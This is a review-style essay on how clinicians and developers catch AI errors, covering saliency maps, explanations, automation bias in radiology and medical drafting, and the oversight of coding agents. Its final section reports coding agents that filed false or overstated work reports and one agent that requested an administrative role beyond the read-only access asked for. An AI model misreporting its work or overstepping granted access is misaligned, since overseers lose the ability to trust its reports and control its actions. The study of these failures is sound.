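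Probes can also predict errors in general. In *HALP* (2026), they predicted false answers before the model had written a word, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.94 in seven of eight models. But a probe that does well on its own may add little to the information already available from the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added internal states to a strong detector that used only outputs, and its AUROC rose by 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

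The gain from adding internal states may be larger when the model's own confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In *CLOSE*, adding them raised the overall AUROC only slightly, from 0.90–0.95 to 0.92–0.96. But among objects to which the model had given about the same probability, it rose from 0.50–0.77 to 0.65–0.86.

Detecting whether an answer came from the image at all is harder. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled an answer as suspect if the model gave nearly the same one without the image. Simple probes of the models' main internal pathway identified these answers with about 57% to 75% accuracy. Another kind of probe reached 98%, but it compared matched pairs of answers about the same image, one suspect and one not, and a radiologist checking a single report has no such pair.

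Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models seldom give, and most need examples with known answers. Vo and colleagues used about 5,600 labelled pictures to train a probe to distinguish four legs from five. A hospital that wanted to catch missed pneumothoraces this way would need labelled films, and a different set for missed fractures. If the probe were accurate enough, the hospital could show radiologists the probe's finding directly instead of converting it into a confidence score.

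## Whether explanations and saliency maps help reviewers

An explanation may give a reviewer something to examine, which a confidence score does not. Suppose an AI system reports pneumonia on a chest film and highlights the part of the film that influenced it most. If the highlight falls on a pacemaker, the radiologist can see that the evidence is bad and reject the answer. Developers hope that explanations will expose wrong answers this way, including those that look normal on their own.

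Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. It doesn't have to describe accurately how the model reached that answer. An explanation could be wrong about the model's reasoning and still point to a sentence that settles the question. A complete list of the model's weights would be accurate, but nobody could use it to check the answer.

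Two of their examples use highlighted text. In one, an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can verify the answer from the highlight alone. In the other, an AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does praise the effects but ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader who checks only the highlight will accept the wrong answer.

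Fok and Weld also tabulated 29 earlier results to see which showed complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. All five results with explanations that allowed verification showed it. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people achieved it with explanations but also with just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and knowing the results could have influenced where they drew the line. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could help people catch more errors and still leave the pair less accurate than a very good AI alone.

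Some answers are easier to verify than their opposites. If an AI states that a maze has a way out, a valid route proves it. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route may work. If the AI states that there is no way out, it has no route to draw. Similarly, an AI that reports "no pneumothorax" has no pneumothorax to mark on the image.

### Reasons that persuade either way

An explanation can persuade people to accept an answer without helping them verify it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions). Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also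 saw highlighted phrases or a short written argument.

Explanations did not reliably improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

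For the logic questions, the researchers took explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and just as concisely, so participants couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one by its style.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly on their own, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's clear mistakes and learned to rely on it less. So explanations may help with errors that people would recognise anyway, but this result is weaker evidence that they help with errors that look right.

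The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both possible answers. In a pilot study, this did less harm than a one-sided explanation when the AI was wrong, but helped less when it was right. They then built a version that gave the counter-argument only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. The AI's confidence was below the threshold for seven of its eight mistakes in each set of reviews, so the counter-argument appeared for those, but overall accuracy did not reliably improve. The counter-argument would not appear for a prior-driven error that a model made with 95% confidence.

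### How a saliency map is made

A saliency map is an overlay, usually a coloured heat map, that marks the parts of an image said to have influenced a model's output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The most common method was Grad-CAM, used in 20 of the studies.

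Grad-CAM works on image classifiers whose last image-processing layer produces a set of coarse grids, A₁, A₂ and so on. Each grid records where in the image the model has detected some feature. To explain a diagnosis, the method calculates how much the score for that diagnosis would change if the values in a grid rose slightly. The average of these changes gives the grid its weight, w. The map is then

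map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Software stretches the result to the size of the film and colours it. Because the formula replaces every negative total with zero, the map leaves out areas that counted against the diagnosis, which a reviewer looking for a mistake would want to see. Some other methods pass the score backwards through the model layer by layer. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record how the score changes, much as Zhang did by blurring.

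A saliency map can look sensible without reflecting what the model has learned. In 2018, researchers tested for this by replacing trained models' weights with random numbers. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, apparently because they were mostly tracing edges in the image. Grad-CAM passed this test, but a method can pass it and still mark the wrong place. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of prostate scans in which radiologists found the maps hard to interpret and trusted the AI less because the maps located lesions poorly.

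Even an accurate saliency map shows only which part of the image the model relied on, not whether the model interpreted it correctly. If a model mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax, the map will mark the fold, which is where a radiologist would expect a pneumothorax to be. A model may also reach the right diagnosis while its map marks something irrelevant, and a reviewer who trusts the map will then reject a correct answer.

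When software misses a lesion, it usually has nothing to mark. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, tested software that marked an area of a chest film only if its confidence was at least 15%. Working alone, the software correctly identified an important abnormality on 84.6% of 162 abnormal films. On the other 25 or so, no marking style could have pointed readers to the abnormality, because the software hadn't found it.

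Developers could instead draw a map for a diagnosis that the model rejected. Kale and Bajwa's probes suggest that a model can register a pneumothorax and still output "no", so a map for "pneumothorax" might mark the right spot in those cases. But such maps would probably also mark something on many healthy films, since parts of the image contribute to even a very low score.

### Heat maps in front of clinicians

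Heat maps can help readers accept correct findings. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, five trainee radiologists read 249 emergency chest films three times, with the software's findings outlined, shown as a heat map, or both. They identified an important abnormality on 68.2% of the abnormal films with outlines alone and 71.5% with both, and their false alarms hardly changed. The software alone reached 84.6%, so the trainees must have dismissed many of its correct findings, and they seem to have dismissed fewer when the heat map was added. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so they had no AI errors to catch.

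The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes an experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested explanations of an AI's wrong answers. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their records and chest X-rays. The clinicians worked without AI on some cases, with a standard model on others, and with a deliberately biased model on the rest. About half of them saw image explanations of the AI's answers. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

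| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | AI answer only | AI answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that reviewers lost with the biased model, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

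These explanations did show bad reasoning. Some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. To reject the answer, a clinician had to notice that the highlight was on bone, work out why a model might respond to bone, and conclude that it shouldn't have. If clinicians seldom did that with such an odd highlight, they are unlikely to question one in a plausible place.

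Another experiment compared two kinds of explanation. It gave 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest films with simulated AI advice that was wrong for two of the films. One group saw boxes around the areas behind the advice, a local explanation because it concerns a single answer. The other saw a typical example of the suggested disease, a global explanation of how the system classifies films in general. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, with no reliable difference between the groups. Physicians with boxes also decided faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

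Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, measured the effects of the heat map and the AI's verdict separately. They showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, then a heat map, then the AI's yes-or-no answer with its confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. It missed one abnormality with 99.3% confidence.

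On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heat map and rose to 72.4% after the AI's answer. These averages give students and qualified radiographers equal weight. Students' accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.7% after the heat map, while radiographers' fell only from 68.4% to 64.5%. Students also reported changing their minds because of the heat map more often than radiographers did (23.5% of the time, against 14.3%). Viewers who see a heat map without the AI's answer have to guess whether the coloured area is a finding or just a place the model relied on, which may have confused the less experienced.

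When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after participants saw the heat map and to 57.5% after they saw the AI's answer. No one viewed the same X-rays twice without a heat map, so some of these changes may have come from looking a second time. Over 40% of participants also used a phone, which makes hairline fractures harder to find.

Few studies have tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong answers. In Ud Din and colleagues' review of 51 studies, 24 of the 33 that explicitly measured trust found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested safety. Explanations improved it in two, reduced it in two, made no difference in one and had mixed results in one. In one of the two studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the answers that the researchers knew to be wrong. Both studies that found a benefit used systems designed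 to prevent over-reliance, one of them by presenting contrasting explanations. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, so none of these counts is strong evidence.

### Flaws in written reasoning

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which people find easier to read than a heat map. But these explanations, like a model's confidence ratings, may not reflect how the model reached its answer. This is acceptable by Fok and Weld's standard if the reader can check the stated reasons and they are enough to show whether the answer is correct.

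*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice flaws in such reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step moral judgement of it. The researchers left some of this reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

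The last column of the table shows how often participants missed the flaw and also rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher. The sensitivities are calculated from the detection rates and the false-alarm rate on intact reasoning.

| Reasoning | Flagged as flawed | Sensitivity (d′) | Missed, with high reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 14.5% |
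| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 13.0% |

Participants were about half as sensitive to missing steps as to the other flaws, which explains why they relied so heavily on answers with missing steps. Among people who missed a flaw, reliance was not unusually high when the flaw was a missing step. About 45% of them relied heavily on the answer in that case, compared with 47% for contradictions and 39% for invented details.

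Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. A reader who expects a step can supply it without noticing it is missing, much as people can read "Noah" where the text says "Moses". But the experiment measured flaws in the reasoning, not wrong answers, and moral questions often have no agreed answer.

Confident wording lowered the share of participants who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was intact, since the average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone is 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

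Park and colleagues gave the same task to AI models, which also had most trouble with missing steps. In one test, asking about errors in general caught 31% of the missing steps. Naming the kinds of flaw to look for raised this to 79%, with the same 20% false-alarm rate. Asking specifically about missing steps raised it to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. A list of possible flaws might also help human readers, as the list of findings seems to have helped radiologists notice the breast tumour, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

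Step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy in one trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three GPT-4 outputs: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

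Part of this advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The benefit remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

The trial gives little evidence that the reasoning helped radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. Their answers matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% when they saw little or no explanation. The rate was highest with the five-item list, at 63.3% to 80.0%. These rates don't fully isolate the effect of each format, because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each, and a radiologist might make the same mistake unaided. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options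 seems complete, so doctors are less likely to consider other diagnoses.

### Explanations that could expose an expectation-matching error

An explanation can expose an error that matches expectations only if it gives the reviewer something that would look different if the answer were wrong. HuatuoGPT-Vision's explanation for its false "no pneumothorax" answer would fit a report on any healthy chest, so it gave no independent reason to believe the answer.

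The system could instead show enlarged views of the edges of both lungs next to the words "no pneumothorax". The radiologist would see where a pneumothorax would appear, whether or not the model had detected one. This is closer to highlighting the sentence about Einstein's birthplace than to drawing a heat map, because the radiologist can judge the evidence directly. They could still miss a faint line, and the software would have to choose the views based on anatomy rather than on what the model flagged.

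A coding agent could write code that wrongly ignores refunds and still write a convincing paragraph about how the code handles them. A worked example with a $50 charge, a $50 refund and a total of $50 would make the mistake obvious, but someone has to choose an example that includes a refund.

Showing alternatives can also help if the reviewer gets the evidence for each. Fok and Weld imagine a maze in which an AI names the nearest of three exits. A route to that exit doesn't prove that the others are further away, so Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses gave a short reason for each, but the radiologists could not compare those reasons as easily as someone could compare the lengths of three routes.

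The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, where a drawn route made the largest mazes much easier to check. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations* recommends such explanations to designers, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users. For a radiology report, the hospital would also have to decide which negative statements need evidence. Views of the lung edges would not help a radiologist find a rib fracture that the report also leaves out.

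## How clinicians review AI output

A radiologist may judge a single AI suggestion about a scan, while a family doctor may edit an AI-drafted reply to a patient. A hospital may run one tool on thousands of patients and expect its staff to notice if the tool goes wrong. Most experiments have tested the review of suggestions, usually with far more wrong advice than clinicians would see in practice.

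### Suggestions about a scan

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, although the experiment used no AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

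Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that only five radiologists were in the very experienced group. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these gaps include both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones. Without a suggestion, a radiologist would probably have scored somewhere in between.

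A wrong BI-RADS rating has the same form as a right one, so how plausible it seemed would depend on the mammogram and on how far off the rating was. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists can be misled, but not how often this would happen in screening. Frequent errors may also have made the radiologists more wary. In a clinic they might follow a larger share of the wrong suggestions, but there would be far fewer of them.

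Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used real mistakes made by commercial software. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one in the brain can burst and kill. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had wrongly marked at least one normal structure that resembles an aneurysm, such as a loop in a vessel or the funnel-shaped start of a small branch.

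| Readers (three per group) | False marks rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI → with AI | Aneurysms found | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% → 23% | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% → 47% | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
| Very experienced | 63% → 63% | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% |

Specificity is the share of patients without an aneurysm whom the readers correctly cleared. The software both helped and misled the trainees most. With AI, they recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 false findings, compared with 9 without it. Some of these recommendations may have reflected caution rather than belief, since two radiologists in the study said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

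These errors were plausible but only partly matched expectations, because few people (about 2%) have a brain aneurysm. False marks on half of all scans would be unusual in practice, but a radiologist may well find that most marks are false. For example, if the software marks 95% of patients with an aneurysm and 10% of those without, then in 1,000 patients it would mark 19 correctly and 98 wrongly.

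The study barely covers aneurysms that the software misses. Many of the scan readers who took part weren't very concerned about misses, because they assumed the developers had tuned the software to find nearly everything. The British mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues suggests that they should be concerned. Readers in that experiment found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used the AI than when they didn't. Screening radiologists expect unmarked mammograms, because few of the women have cancer. But the experiment's test set contained far more AI errors than a radiologist would meet in practice. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, 14 of the 60 cases were AI misses and 14 were false alarms.

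Radiologists also give up their own correct answers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists saw deliberately wrong AI advice. When they saw the advice before reading the image, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after reading the image, they abandoned a correct first impression to follow it in 33.9%. Explanations roughly halved both rates, a much better result than Jabbour's group found with hospital clinicians.

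### Gains to set against the misses

AI support can improve screening overall even though it causes some misses. Sánchez reviews the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was the same. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

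A rough calculation shows how such gains can outweigh the harm that Taib and colleagues found. Suppose an AI system finds 90% of cancers, and readers who use it detect 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers it misses, as in that experiment. That lowers overall detection by 3.2 points. The system still helps overall if readers detect at least 3.6 points more of the cancers it does find. If it finds only 80% of cancers, they have to detect 8 points more. The net gain in MASAI was 6.7 points, but some women could still have had a cancer missed that a radiologist would have found without AI.

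Other gains are less certain. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists read mammograms alone, then reread them four weeks later with a real AI tool. They recognised 72.0% of the breasts that experts rated as suspicious on the first reading and 82.3% on the second. But nobody reread the mammograms without AI, so the second look may explain part of the improvement. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports another study, in which three of five radiologists read faster with AI and four became more confident, but accuracy did not improve.

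Physicians also ignore good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with images because a radiologist can check a marked spot quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this hypothesis.

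### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Training in AI does not reliably protect physicians from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. The physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group's recommendations were unaltered, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

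Physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the scores average all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 23 points in the cases where it appeared.

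The errors were clinically significant, but that doesn't show whether a physician would have expected such a diagnosis. Half of the cases contained errors, which is probably more than an unaltered model would make, given GPT-4's score in Goh's trial.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling such results automation bias, because wrong information from any source has this effect. A colleague's mistaken opinion might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. The trial can't test this, because both groups had ChatGPT and differed only in whether its advice was sound.

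To find out whether physicians do worse when wrong recommendations are labeled "AI", researchers would need a control group that received the same recommendations, word for word, under a colleague's name. Two more groups should receive correct recommendations, one under each label, to show whether physicians give AI more weight even when it is right. A group without recommendations would show how much the wrong advice worsens physicians' performance.

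*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all of the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians significantly less accurate under either label, and Sánchez reports that the harm was similar. This supports the objection, but the Greek grading experiment is partial evidence against it, because teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague, though only when the suggested score was too harsh.

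The objection is about why physicians follow wrong advice. But if a hospital gives its physicians a source of advice that is sometimes wrong, patients face the same risk whether the physicians trust it because it is a machine or because they trust advice in general.

### Draft radiology reports

Radiologists catch most errors when proofreading is their whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which researchers put omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right into 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. Some of these errors, such as misspellings, are odd enough for a reader to notice without looking at the scan.

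A radiologist editing an AI draft has to interpret the scan and correct the text at the same time. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues tested this with one radiologist and two trainees in a pilot study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024). They used GPT-4 to simulate AI drafts for 20 chest CT scans and planted one to three errors in half of them, including invented and omitted findings. The readers edited either these drafts or a standard template for a normal chest.

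The finished reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors when readers started from an AI draft and 0.38 when they started from the template, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the AI draft. Some of the researchers work part-time for a company that develops AI for radiology.

These averages give only a rough upper limit on the share of errors left in. An average of 0.27 over 30 reports is about eight errors. About 15 of the 30 drafts had planted errors, with between 15 and 45 planted errors in total. Even if all eight remaining errors were planted, the readers left in at most about half of the planted errors, not counting any too minor to be clinically significant. The readers may also have made some of the eight themselves.

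Acosta and colleagues did not report which kinds of error remained after review, but their software probably made some easier to catch. It highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether true or false. An invented pneumothorax would be highlighted, but if the draft missed a real one, the usual "no pneumothorax" would appear without highlighting.

Radiologists using a good system would probably see errors in fewer than half of the drafts. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of AI reports and 3.0% of reports by other radiologists. These rates are only roughly comparable to the rate of one half, because the reports were on chest X-rays and the researchers counted only critical errors.

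In live use, AI drafts save time without an obvious loss of quality. *GenAI Boosts Radiology Reporting Efficiency* describes a study of 23,960 X-rays in which radiologists took an average of 159.8 seconds per report with AI drafts and 189.2 seconds without them. Morton, in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, reports no decrease in clinical accuracy. But average accuracy could look stable even if radiologists missed a rare finding slightly more often.

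Radiologists may also edit less as they get used to the drafts. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment with five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays. The share of drafts the radiologists approved without changes rose considerably over time, which the researchers interpret as growing confidence. Whether that confidence was justified depends on how many of the unedited drafts were wrong.

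### Clinical notes and replies to patients

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. Physicians missed omissions about as often as objective errors. The AI models that Fox and colleagues tested as checkers, however, were much worse at finding omissions than at finding added or altered facts.

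The comparison doesn't show whether plausible errors survived more often than odd ones, since an omission or a factual error can be either. But errors are common in real drafts, so such studies can use realistic error rates. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used AI to check 1,570 drafts from Stanford's hospital system, and the AI flagged errors in about a fifth. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found errors in 57, though the researchers had deliberately included a high proportion of flagged drafts.

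Chen and colleagues also found that the drafts clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, down from 0.69, but subtle reasoning errors and omissions made up a larger share of those that remained. This shift would be expected if clinicians mainly notice obvious errors. However, choosing a good draft is different from correcting a bad one, and clinicians reject most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4% of them.

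*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes. One note contained a plausible but false statement that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six physicians who edited this draft removed the claim, and the least experienced left it in.

The audit also found six omissions. When the six physicians wrote their own notes on the same cases, they left out the same item 21 times out of 36. The researchers conclude that the missing items were probably minor. This overlap also means that a physician may see nothing wrong with a draft that omits what they would have omitted themselves.

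Even after clinicians edit them, AI-written documents can also contain more invented content than physician-written ones. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, trainee doctors made over 20% fewer edits to AI-written summaries of hospital stays than to physician-written ones. Senior doctors then rated the edited AI summaries about one point higher for invented content on a ten-point scale. Most of the invented content was minor, and the senior doctors attributed much of it to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

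AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, also make frequent errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. An examination is a normal part of a clinical note, so a physician could easily approve the invented one unless they remembered that the consultation was by telephone. Many errors are less serious. A study cited in *Beyond accuracy and time saved* found omissions in 18% of 356 notes and inventions in 11.5%, but potentially serious errors in only 5.3%.

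Human review works better on some kinds of draft than on others. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People may have caught so many because misheard words often make no sense in context, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

### One tool across many patients

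Some errors look reasonable in each case and become visible only when someone examines many cases together. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Together with its specificity of 83%, these figures imply roughly the following results per 1,000 stays.

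| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff could easily notice that about seven in eight alerts were false. The missed cases would be harder to notice, because about 95% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis. A tool that never gave an alert would be right about 93% of the time. Patients without an alert had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for all patients, and a physician who sees one patient at a time can't easily detect such a small difference.

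Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar problem in software that used past health spending as a measure of illness to select patients for extra care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how much help Black patients needed. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A low score for one patient would not look wrong, because many patients need little extra care. The researchers found the error by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

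Clinicians who use a tool for a long time may also get worse at catching what it misses. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detector and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so differences in patients or season may explain part of the drop. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that measured only examinations with AI could therefore see its results improve while its doctors' unaided skill declined.

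## How people check agents and robots

A clinician who checks an AI draft can compare it with the scan or the patient. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files, and the person overseeing it often has little besides the agent's own account of its work. That person may see a plan before the agent starts, requests for permission while it runs, a summary when it stops, and the finished product. They can miss an error that matches their expectations in any of these.

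A plan can look right because it is the usual one. A developer who asks for a way to bill customers in instalments will expect the agent to add a database table, write the payment code and run some tests, and may not notice that the plan omits refunds. The agent may also depart from a good plan later. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) had seen agents make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later.

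A permission request may be for an expected type of action but contain a wrong detail. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how someone at the company asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped the attempt. A person who has asked for access expects a request to assign a role, and will see the problem only by reading which role it is.

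In its summary, an agent can report the result a step should have had rather than its actual result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a developer's server could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that this ensured the tables existed. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code called a routine that discarded every database command it was supposed to run.

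The finished product can pass its tests and still be wrong, as the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did.

### Reports of work that did not happen

Yang and colleagues compared 435 agents' reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version.

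Some of the wrong claims were odd enough for users to notice immediately. When an agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported a total of 14, the user asked how the number had jumped. If the agent had added three items and reported the expected total of ten, the user would have had no reason to ask. All 339 claims came from cases where users challenged an agent, so they probably underrepresent errors that match expectations.

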